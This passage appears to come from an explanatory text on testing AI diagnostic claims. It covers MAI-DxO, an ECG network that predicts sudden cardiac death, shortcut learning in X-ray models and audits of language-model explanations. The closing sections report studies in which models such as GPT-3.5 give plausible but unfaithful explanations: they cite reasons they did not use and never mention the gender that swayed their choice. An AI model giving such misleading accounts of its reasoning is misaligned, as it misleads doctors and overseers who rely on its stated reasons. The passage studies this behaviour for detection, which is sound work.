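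The reviewers knew these scores when they judged the candidates. They may have put less effort into candidates with low scores and missed some true diagnoses. They may also have read ambiguous evidence more generously when the model was confident, in which case their judgement was not fully independent of the model's. Formal criteria limit this effect but leave room for judgement, for example about whether a patient's symptoms are specific enough to a gene.

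Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where evidence is poor. Viñas's recent study suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows that it is wrong. To counter this, a reviewer could classify the variant before seeing the model's score or argument. The team could also mix in unmarked variants that the model had not chosen and see how often reviewers accept them.

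### Choosing the test that separates two diagnoses

A geneticist with a candidate variant knows roughly which test to order. In most of medicine, there are dozens of options, and many would give the same result whether the obvious diagnosis or the unexpected one is correct. The best test is the one whose likely results differ most between the two diagnoses, which means it has the most informative likelihood ratios.

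*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who became intoxicated while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3, working alone, focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan (MRI) and a recording of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and reached a wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. MAI-DxO, a system Microsoft built on top of the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital and asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a blood test then found raised acetone, which the body makes from one of the alcohols used in sanitizer. MAI-DxO's total cost was $795.

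Invented numbers can illustrate why the question and the blood test were better choices. Suppose that, before any testing, antibiotic toxicity is four times as likely as hand sanitizer, and that no other cause is possible. A doctor who ran no tests and always blamed the antibiotics would be right 80% of the time. The last column shows how often a doctor would be right after running one test and choosing the more likely diagnosis.

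| Possible finding | Chance if sanitizer | Chance if antibiotics | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed brain activity on the EEG | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Abnormality on the MRI | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Patient admits drinking sanitizer | 60% | 1% | 91% |
| High acetone in the blood | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The figure for acetone is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.95$. The first term covers sanitizer patients with high acetone, and the second covers antibiotic patients without high acetone. The EEG adds nothing because both causes slow brain activity equally often. The MRI gives a little information, but not enough for either result to change the diagnosis.

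The doctor should ask the question first because it is easy and safe. An admission makes sanitizer 60 times as likely relative to antibiotics, but a denial makes it only about 2.5 times less likely, since people lie or forget. The acetone test is informative whether it is positive or negative, so a doctor who wants to give the AI's claim a fair chance of failing should choose a test like it.

As with the failing disk at the shop, a third cause could explain a positive result. Heavy drinkers who stop eating can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that also raises acetone. High acetone would therefore be evidence against antibiotics as the cause, but it wouldn't prove that the patient drank sanitizer. The doctor would need to measure the alcohol itself or the acidity of the blood. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models saved money by considering fewer diagnoses, and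 so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

### MAI-DxO and its simulated patients

MAI-DxO makes choosing tests an explicit step by instructing a language model to play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates the list after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. The third looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. The fourth questions the cost, and the fifth checks for errors. The third doctor's role is closest to what a sceptical doctor would do with an unexpected diagnosis, but the same model plays all five, so a gap in its knowledge affects the whole panel.

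In the 2025 version, the main benefit for the strongest model, o3, was cheaper testing. On 304 difficult published cases, its accuracy rose from 78.6% alone to 81.9% within MAI-DxO, while the cost of testing fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports scores of 83% for MAI-DxO, 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references, and 22% for physicians without them. On separate, more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could have referred hard cases to specialists.

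These tests were simulated. In the version that Nori and colleagues describe, a second language model had the case file, including the final diagnosis, and gave the system each finding on request. If the system ordered a test the original doctors had not run, the second model invented a plausible result that fit the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight and found that none gave away the diagnosis. But an invented result cannot confirm a diagnosis as a laboratory result can, because it came from a model that already had the diagnosis. Real tests can also come back late or wrong, and some injure patients.

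The 304 complex cases included no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. An AI that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not score worse on these cases, but in an ordinary clinic it would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system and physicians will independently assess the same patients. According to EconoTimes, the company has not given a start date.

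A patient who hears an unexpected diagnosis from an AI can't interpret a biopsy or classify a genetic variant, but can ask the doctor which result would rule out the diagnosis and whether the proposed test could give that result. The patient can also ask whether the test would show that the condition is causing the symptoms or only that it is present. For example, worn discs often appear on scans of people with and without back pain.

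## Testing a signal in medical data that no human had noticed

A biopsy or a gene sequence can confirm one patient's diagnosis, but an AI sometimes finds a link that only shows up across thousands of patients. Suppose it reports that people with a certain pattern in a heart recording have a 7% chance of dying suddenly within a year. No test on a single patient can confirm this, because most people with the pattern will survive the year even if the AI is right, and some people without it will die suddenly. Researchers have to compare groups of patients and rule out chance, quirks of the equipment and other differences between the groups.

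### A warning in the electrocardiogram

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 Americans a year. An implanted defibrillator can detect a fatal heart rhythm and stop it with a shock, but doctors struggle to work out who needs one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement called the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal LVEF or never had the scan. Obermeyer (2025) reports in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, a statement to a US House committee, that two-thirds of defibrillators never fire.

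Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues looked for a better warning of sudden cardiac death in the electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and very common recording of the heart's electrical activity. They matched more than 440,000 ECGs from one region of Sweden to death certificates and trained a neural network to predict sudden death within a year. *Nature* published the study, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, in June 2026.

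According to Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026), the network put 2.2% of the Swedish sample in a high-risk group, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year. Patients with a reduced LVEF made up 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of them died suddenly. Only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had a known reduced LVEF. Many of the others may never have had an ultrasound to measure it, since about 78% of the recordings in an earlier round of testing came from patients with no LVEF on record. The fairer comparison is among patients whose measured LVEF was normal. The network found a group of them with a sudden death rate of 6.4%, still higher than the 4.6% for patients with a reduced LVEF.

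In that earlier round, flagged patients had about 12 times the odds of sudden death, but the baseline was only 0.52% a year, so a flag is far from a prediction that somebody will die. The network flagged only 20% of the recordings that preceded a sudden death, compared with 18% for reduced LVEF. The two measures work better together. Patients with both warnings had by far the worst survival, while those with a reduced LVEF and no flag did quite well.

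### Data locked away until the end

A neural network can find patterns even in random numbers, as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out. Suppose researchers test 1,000 useless features, each with a 5% chance of seeming to predict death. About 50 will seem to work. If the researchers test those 50 on new patients, only two or three will seem to work again. These patients must be new to the developers as well as to the model, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model and checking it on the same patients will gradually fit it to them. Data that nobody has used in this way are called held-out data.

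Obermeyer's team divided the Swedish patients at random into three parts. They trained the network on 30%, checked it on another 30% during development, and left the remaining 40% untouched. All of a patient's recordings went into the same part, so the network could not score well by recognising patients it had trained on. *Nature*'s referees first saw results from the second part. Obermeyer told the editor that if the paper moved forward, the team would retrain the network on the first 60%, freeze it, and reproduce the main results on the untouched 40%. He accepted that the journal might change its mind after seeing those results.

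The table compares the two sets of results. The AUC is the chance that the network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen recording that preceded the outcome than to a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | First submission | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish recordings in the test | 89,414, seen during development | 119,541, locked away |
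| AUC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Size of the high-risk group | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden deaths in that group within a year | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| AUC for dangerous heart rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for arrhythmic cardiac arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The network would probably have done worse on the locked data if the team had fitted it to the patients they checked it on. It did slightly better in Sweden, perhaps because it had twice as many recordings to learn from.

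Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, a review of AI measurement in economics, argue that where a hypothesis came from does not matter if the procedure that produced it did not use the held-out data. Researchers can therefore test an expert's hunch and an AI's discovery in the same way, and they can check whether a network's predictions hold without first understanding the network. Such tests are less common than they should be. Obermeyer told the House committee that most AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration come with few guarantees that they were tested on new data.

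### Patients in the United States and Taiwan

The locked recordings came from the same region as the rest, so they cannot show whether the signal depends on local equipment or on how local doctors fill in death certificates. So the team also ran the network on American and Taiwanese data, without adjusting it to either.

Neither dataset recorded quite the same outcome. *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the American dataset covered almost 140,000 patients. It recorded two dangerous heart rhythms that can cause sudden death, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia. Among the riskiest 2.2% of recordings, 29.1% were followed by one of these rhythms within a year, compared with 3.8% of all recordings. The Taiwanese data came from emergency patients, and the comparison was between people who later had a cardiac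 arrest and people who did not. Only about 67 of the 4,107 Taiwanese records were cardiac arrest cases, so the AUC for that dataset is much less certain.

One referee called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The team kept them, arguing that every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws. Cardiologists who distrusted death certificates had found the Taiwanese results reassuring because investigators there had reviewed each case in detail. Defibrillator specialists cared most about the heart rhythms in the American records. The team's argument is good because an error specific to Swedish death certificates could not easily produce a signal that also predicts recorded heart rhythms in the United States.

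The same referee asked why the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States (an AUC of 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where it was trained. The team gave two reasons. First, risk varies more among American patients, which makes them easier to rank, and the predicted risks were indeed more than four times as spread out. Second, American hospitals earn more when they document these rhythms, so they probably look harder for them. The team could not confirm the second reason because the Swedish records showed only a handful of patients with portable heart monitors.

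Another referee noticed that the team had labelled the riskiest 1.8% in each country as high-risk, which a clinic could not do without first knowing the risks of its whole population. The team then applied the Swedish cutoff, a predicted risk of 4.0%, everywhere. In the American data, this cutoff flagged 22.6% of recordings for follow-up, and 10.9% of the flagged recordings preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year. The ranking of patients therefore carried over to a new country much better than the cutoff did.

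### A death the network should not predict

The network might have learned to recognise frail or very ill patients, who die more often of almost everything. It would then predict sudden cardiac death fairly well without having found anything about heart rhythm. To test for this, the team used a negative control, an outcome that the claimed cause should not affect. If the network had found a sign of rhythm trouble, it should predict cardiac arrests caused by a rhythm failure but not those with other causes.

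The network predicted arrhythmic arrests better than other arrests, with AUCs of about 0.77 and 0.585. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 0.545 to 0.662, which is above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the network probably picked up a little general illness too, but not enough to explain its success with arrhythmic arrests. This comparison would not expose a confounder that affects only heart rhythm, such as a drug that alters the ECG and also disturbs the rhythm.

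A referee found a possible flaw in the Swedish data. Among the riskiest patients, sudden deaths kept rising with predicted risk, but recorded dangerous rhythms levelled off. Some of these deaths might therefore have had other causes that a defibrillator could not treat. The team replied that a doctor can record a rhythm only if the patient survives long enough. In a simulation, the same levelling off appeared when doctors caught about 10% fewer rhythms in the riskiest tenth of patients. This makes the team's explanation possible but does not show that it is correct, and the paper mentions both explanations.

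### Reshaping a heartbeat until the signal shows

These tests can show that the network predicts something, but not what signal it uses. The usual tool for explaining such a network is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that influenced the answer most. A cardiologist who sees a highlighted stretch of an ECG still doesn't know what is unusual about it.

The team built a second neural network to show what the first one was detecting. Code & Cure, a podcast that discussed the paper, describes the second network as a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate realistic examples of its training data. It compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the heartbeat from them, so small changes to the numbers produce slightly different heartbeats. The team started with a real low-risk patient's trace and changed it step by step, each time in a direction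 that raised the first network's risk score. Played in sequence, the steps show a safe heartbeat gradually turning into a dangerous one.

The restriction to realistic heartbeats is essential. Altering a single pixel can change an image-reading network's answer, so a program free to change the trace in any way could raise the score by adding specks that mean nothing to a doctor.

Most of the changes in the film, such as a shift in the direction of the heart's electrical activity, were ones cardiologists already associated with risk. This was a useful check on the method, because it recovered what people already knew. One new change appeared in aVL, one of the twelve electrical viewpoints, called leads, that a standard ECG shows. The end of the tall spike that accompanies each beat became slurred, so the line came down less cleanly.

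A generated heartbeat shows only what raises the network's score, so the team had to measure the slurring in real recordings to find out whether it is associated with actual deaths. They used two simple measures: how steeply the trace changes and how sharply it bends.

One referee pointed out that the new shape tends to occur with a known one, a tilt in the heart's electrical axis, and asked how much the new one added. The team had adjusted for the tilt, the heart rate and the lengths of the standard waves and intervals. After this adjustment, a difference of one standard deviation in the steepness of the trace in aVL was associated with a difference of 0.10 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death, compared with 0.08 for the tilt. By this measure, the new shape adds about as much as the tilt. However, another measure, how sharply the trace in aVL bends, had no clear relationship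 with sudden death after the same adjustment.

Another referee found it almost startling that so much depended on one lead. The team had repeated the experiment several times, and aVL always looked the most different. But when they calculated the two measures in the other leads, most predicted sudden death about as well as aVL did. Networks trained on one lead at a time had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for all twelve. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because an ECG machine calculates aVL and three other leads from two measurements. Still, people seem to see the signal most easily in aVL, although the network can detect it in almost every lead.

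The visible feature is also only a small part of what the network uses. Either measure of slurring in aVL has an AUC of 0.58 by itself. A cardiologist who learns to spot the slurring will have a new clue but won't match the network.

The clue's great advantage is that other people can test it without the trained network. A referee complained that the team had not released the network, and the team replied that they were unsure how European privacy law would apply. But anybody with a collection of ECGs can calculate the slurring and see whether it predicts sudden death.

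The same method has worked outside medicine. Dell and Rambachan describe a study of how judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. A neural network could partly predict the decisions from mug shots. A procedure for naming what the network had found identified two features, how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendants looked. Both still predicted the decisions in held-out data.

### A marker with a conjectured cause

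The evidence supports calling the slurring a marker, but its cause is much less certain. Obermeyer's team suggests fibrosis, scarring in the heart muscle that could break up the electrical signal as it spreads. A referee asked them to label this clearly as speculative, and they agreed.

Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that some of the high-risk patients had MRI scans, which showed subtle, widespread scarring. Nobody has yet confirmed the scarring with biopsies. Doctors tend to order heart MRI scans for people they already suspect of having heart disease, so the scanned patients may not be typical of the high-risk group.

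The conjecture is that scarring both slurs the trace and contributes to the deaths, and either part could be wrong. Comparing biopsies from patients with and without the slurring could test whether scarring occurs with it. To show that scarring causes the deaths, researchers would need something closer to an intervention, such as a treatment that reduces scarring and also prevents sudden death.

For choosing who should have a defibrillator, the cause may not matter much. A defibrillator stops a dangerous rhythm whatever started it.

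### Would a defibrillator help these patients?

Some high-risk patients already had defibrillators, so the team compared their deaths with what they would have expected. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

$M = a + bR + cD + dRD$

where *M* is the probability of death, *R* is 1 for a high-risk ECG and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 for a patient with a defibrillator and 0 otherwise. The number *b* is the extra risk that goes with a high-risk ECG, and *c* is the difference between low-risk patients with and without a defibrillator. The number of interest is *d*, the further difference a defibrillator makes among high-risk patients.

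A referee noticed that *c* was positive for sudden cardiac death, as if defibrillators caused it. The team explained that doctors give defibrillators to patients who worry them, often because of signs that the ECG does not capture. Using *d* removes this bias only if doctors choose patients in a similar way in both groups. The team checked the method on patients with a reduced LVEF, for whom randomized trials had already measured the benefit, and got a result similar to that of the trials.

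The published estimate is that high-risk patients with defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die than expected. Dockrill and Patient Care Online both interpret this as a lower risk of sudden cardiac death, but HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports it as a lower risk of death in general. The first submission's figure of 60.3% was for death from any cause.

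An unmeasured confounder could still be responsible. Doctors rarely implant a defibrillator in somebody who is dying of another disease, so the patients who have one may have been healthier to begin with. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the result. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simple version in 2017, called the E-value. A 54.4% reduction is a risk ratio of 0.456. For a ratio below 1, the calculation starts with its inverse, 1/0.456, or 2.19:

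$E = 2.19 + \sqrt{2.19 \times (2.19 - 1)} \approx 3.8$

Poor health could explain away the whole benefit only if it made death at least 3.8 times as likely and was at least 3.8 times as common among the patients without defibrillators, or if one of these ratios was lower and the other was high enough to compensate. If both ratios were 3, a confounder could distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most 3 × 3/(3 + 3 − 1), or 1.8. The true risk ratio could then be as high as 0.82, which would shrink the benefit from 54% to 18%.

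Whether an E-value of 3.8 is reassuring depends on the outcome. If the outcome is death from any cause, a confounder that strong is easy to imagine. Suppose 15% of the high-risk patients without defibrillators had an illness that made death ten times as likely, and none of those with defibrillators did. The death rate among patients without defibrillators would be 2.35 times the rate among those with them, even if the devices did nothing. Such an illness would matter less if the outcome is sudden cardiac death alone. The E-value is also approximate, because the 54.4% comes from a regression rather than a direct comparison of two groups.

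Obermeyer's team says only randomized trials can settle the question, and a trial looks feasible. If a defibrillator halved a yearly death rate of 7%, researchers would need about 630 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would have to screen roughly 58,000 recordings to find enough high-risk patients, assuming every patient agreed to take part.

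For now, the team plans to offer flagged patients a patch that monitors their heart continuously, according to HCPLive. Some unflagged patients should wear it too. Otherwise, doctors will find more rhythm problems in flagged patients partly because they are monitoring them more closely. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

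### Knee pain that standard grading missed

Obermeyer had earlier worked with a team that used a similar approach to challenge an accepted explanation. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients. The difference barely shrinks after researchers allow for the arthritis radiologists see on X-rays, so many researchers looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the standard system for grading arthritis on X-rays is based on decades-old studies of white British patients, and it might have missed damage that causes pain.

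In 2021 the team trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from their X-rays alone, without showing it the radiologists' grades. They used 25,049 X-rays for development and tested the network on 11,320 from other patients. Black patients in the test group reported worse pain, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seemed to come from something visible in the knee, although more than half of the gap remained.

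This result would be misleading if the network had worked out each patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, because the gap would then shrink without anyone having found a cause in the knee. But the network also predicted pain better than the standard grade among patients of the same race. To test whether diverse training data mattered, the team had also trained a version on data from no Black patients. That version could hardly have learned that Black patients report more pain, but it still explained more than twice as much of the gap as the standard grade did. A version trained on the same number of more diverse patients explained almost five times as much as the standard grade.

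The team could not say which features of the knee the network used. The ECG study went further by producing a feature that doctors can look at and measure. Later work on the same knee X-rays also showed that a network can easily find a signal unrelated to the body.

### When the hidden signal comes from the equipment

Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer* describes how researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee cannot show this, but the networks predicted it surprisingly well. They used differences between X-ray machines and between hospitals, whose patients presumably had different diets. When the researchers removed one clue, the networks used another. The networks could also learn to tell the year an X-ray was taken.

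Testing on held-out data may not reveal the problem. Suppose that two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and that 40% of the patients at the first have a disease but only 5% at the second. A network that only detects whether an X-ray came from the first hospital's machine will have an AUC of 0.75. It will score about the same on held-out patients from these two hospitals, because they were X-rayed on the same machines. Among patients from just one of the hospitals it will do no better than guessing, and at a third hospital with a different machine its score should fall sharply.

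Real networks have failed in this way. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* reports that the accuracy of networks for detecting pneumonia varied substantially between hospital systems, and that some networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounders rather than signs of the disease.

The misleading clue can also be a trace of treatment. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network is most accurate for patients whose doctors already know the diagnosis. Researchers can expose this by scoring X-rays with and without drains separately. One such network had an AUC of 0.96 on X-rays with drains and 0.89 on those without. It had therefore learned something about lungs too, but its overall score overstated how well it worked on patients who had not yet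 been treated.

If nobody knows what the misleading clue might be, researchers can cover part of the image, much as an ablation test removes a reason that an AI cites. A network that still detects lung disease with the lungs covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence of such shortcuts in chest X-rays. The method was less useful for glaucoma, an eye disease, where scores on the covered images revealed no shortcut. A network can also use the wrong feature within the right part of an image, and neither covering nor a saliency map will reliably reveal this. The saliency maps for the networks that predicted who avoided refried beans were spurious.

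*RoentMod* used a generative model to add signs of one disease to chest X-rays that had shown none, then gave the altered images to existing networks. The networks often raised their estimates for other diseases too, which suggests that they had learned which diseases tend to occur together. These researchers chose the change themselves and measured how the scores responded, whereas the ECG team let the network's score determine how the heartbeat changed.

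The beer result is a reason to be cautious about the knee-pain study, because both used the same collection of X-rays. The knee-pain team had looked for signs that their network relied on image artefacts or on one recruitment site, and found none. But such checks can't easily rule out the problem when a network switches to a new clue whenever someone removes the last one. Testing the network on patients from outside the collection would be more convincing. The ECG network has passed that kind of test in two other countries.

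A doctor with no training in statistics can ask whether a network has worked at hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and whether anyone has checked that it fails to predict things it shouldn't be able to predict. A patient with a high-risk ECG can act before those questions are answered. Obermeyer, quoted in Scientific American, advises using the network's warning as a reason for further tests, such as the ultrasound that many of these patients have never had, but not getting a defibrillator based on the warning alone.

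## Auditing the AI's explanation

The network that predicts sudden cardiac death gives a risk score without reasons, so researchers had to build a second network to find out what the first was detecting. A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. An explanation audit tests whether the answer depends on the stated reasons.

Suppose the AI at the shop blames the backup and cites a log entry showing that the job restarted at 2:08. An engineer deletes the entry from a copy of the logs and asks again, and this time the AI blames the release. The entry evidently drove the original answer, so the explanation passes the audit. The backup could still be harmless if, for example, it was copying to and from a different disk. The audit tests how the AI's answer depends on its input, without examining the checkout itself.

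A failed audit doesn't show that the claim is false, either. If the AI still blames the backup after the engineer deletes the entry, it had another basis for its answer, which could be another good clue in the logs or just a tendency to blame backups.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it names what actually drove the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example that is plausible but not faithful. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. It cited traits or skills in 85% of its explanations and age in 62%, but never gender.

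Matton and colleagues then swapped only the candidates' genders. The model chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. If traits and age had driven the choice, it would still have preferred the 26-year-old, now a man. It sometimes cited the experience that comes with age, and again never mentioned gender. A reader who saw only one version of the question would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

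### Removing the reasons one at a time

The simplest audit is an ablation test, which removes a cited reason from the input and asks again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used it on medical exam questions. They asked each model for its answer and the clinical concepts behind it, then removed the concepts from the question one at a time. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

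$\text{score} = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$

Here *C* is the set of cited concepts, $A(q)$ is the answer to the full question, and $A(q \setminus c)$ is the answer to the question with concept *c* removed.

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini had to choose what else doctors would probably find, and it picked low parathyroid hormone. It based this answer on a diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, the condition that the chromosome 22 deletion causes in the psychosis case.

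| Concept the model cited | Answer after removing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Same | Unused |
| Heart defects | Different | Necessary |
| Mother's substance use | Same | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Necessary |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Necessary |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model added the facial features and the mother's substance use afterwards to justify its answer.

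The last two rows are puzzling because the answer changed both times, though removing either DiGeorge syndrome or low parathyroid hormone should leave all the baby's symptoms in place. The case as Bolla and colleagues print it doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's own conclusion, and it lists low parathyroid hormone only as one of the possible answers. The model may simply have had low confidence in its answer. When Bolla and colleagues reworded this question three times without changing the clinical facts, the model gave a different diagnosis once.

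### Results for six models

Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models included GPT-4o mini, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. On average, removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time.

The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). It was also lower when a model always gave the same answer to a question. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut, such as a memorised association, and then justify them with suitable medical language. They think consistent answers may only show that the shortcut is stable.

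Agreement between models also looked less reassuring, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. For comparison, two lists of five with one item in common share one of nine distinct concepts, or 11%. However, a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. Some of the mismatch may also be due to wording, if one list has "heart defects" where another has "overriding great vessel". The 8.8% is therefore weak evidence that two models reached the same answer in different ways.

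These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and exam questions are much tidier than patients' records. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study that tested explanations by ablation, and that study used multiple-choice questions. We don't know how often models cite reasons they didn't use when they read real records.

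### Answers that would have changed anyway

The 23.3% should be compared with the effect of other edits, because a model's answer can change for no good reason. Rewording a question without removing any facts changed the answer about 22.5% of the time, averaged over the six models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested the same models on 150 questions from the same collection, adding a sentence that gave a patient's age, sex and race. This changed 20.3% of the answers. Some of the additions made no sense in context, such as a 45-year-old introduced before a case about a newborn. Even so, removing a reason that a model had cited changed its answer only slightly more often than these other edits did.

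The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Removing a cited concept changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 33% of the time, compared with 14% for rewording, so at least some of the concepts it cited probably mattered. OpenBioLLM's answer changed 28% of the time when a cited concept was removed and 51% of the time after rewording. When rewording changes a model's answers this often, an ablation test reveals almost nothing about its reasons.

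Guessing can raise the score. A model that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of removals and score 0.80, higher than any of the six models. This could explain part of the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers, because a model that is guessing is more likely both to answer wrongly and to change its answer. On the questions where MedGemma was least consistent across identical runs, its score was 0.90.

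Anyone running an ablation test should therefore repeat the original question several times, and also remove some facts the AI did not cite. The cited reasons matter only if removing them changes the answer more often than repeating the question or removing uncited facts does.

### When one reason can stand in for another

Ablation can also make a faithful explanation look false. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack if an ECG, a blood test or an X-ray of the heart's arteries shows one. All three are positive for a patient, and the model cites all three. Another model ignores the tests and diagnoses a heart attack in every man over 60 with chest pain, but cites the same three results because they sound convincing. Removing any one result changes neither model's diagnosis, so the first model's explanation looks as false as the second's.

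| Removed from the record | Model that uses the tests | Model that uses age, sex and pain |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | Heart attack | Heart attack |
| Any two tests | Heart attack | Heart attack |
| All three tests | Another diagnosis | Heart attack |

When the checker removes the tests one at a time, both models score 0 out of 3, although one explanation is completely faithful and the other is invented. This is overdetermination, as in the forest fire with two sufficient causes, and the remedy is the same. The checker removes all three tests together, then restores each one alone. If the answer changes when all three are removed and returns when any one is restored, the model was using them, and each was enough to produce the answer.

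Real evidence usually adds up more gradually. Suppose a diagnosis starts at odds of 1 to 20 and each of three independent findings multiplies the odds by 10. With all three, the odds are 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. Removing one finding lowers the probability to 83%, so the diagnosis stays the same even though the finding mattered a lot. Removing two lowers it to 33%, which probably changes the diagnosis.

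Exam questions, particularly easy ones, often contain several clues to the same answer, so a low score may reflect redundant evidence instead of a shortcut. Redundancy would also explain why scores were lower for correct answers and rose with difficulty. For the model MiniMax, the score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Symptoms were the least necessary kind of concept, at 19.2%, compared with 31.8% for anatomy. Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be wary of explanations based on symptoms, but symptoms of one disease tend to occur together, so when one is removed, another can often take its place.

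The 23.3% figure shows that a doctor can't assume an answer would change if one of the cited findings turned out to be wrong. It doesn't yet show how many of the other concepts played no part in the answers, because removing one term can leave redundant clues in place. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this and list removing several concepts at once as future work.

### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

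Deleting a fact can leave an odd or incomplete case, and the gap itself may change the model's answer. Matton and colleagues instead use a second language model to write realistic variants of a question. The second model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, then changes one and leaves everything else alone. It also writes versions that omit this information. The audited model answers each version many times, so the test can detect a change in an answer's probability even when the most common answer stays the same.

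For a single change, the size of the effect is

$\sum_y P'(y) \ln \frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of answer *y* before the change and $P'(y)$ is the probability afterwards. If nothing changes, the result is 0. For the nursing candidates, swapping the genders gives $0.70 \ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.74)$, or about 0.42. Matton and colleagues then compare each concept's effect with how often the model cites it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the two rise and fall together, which they measure as a correlation. Gender had a clear effect and a citation rate of zero, so it lowers the correlation.

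The comparison also shows which reasons the model leaves out, whereas Bolla's score tests only the reasons the model cites. Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations left out the influence of both bias and safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the models' answers.

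The method assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a set of questions, so that it can get usable estimates from few answers. That is reasonable for a set of job applications, but less so for a single unusual outage. The model that writes the variants may also change more than it was asked to, so someone should read them.

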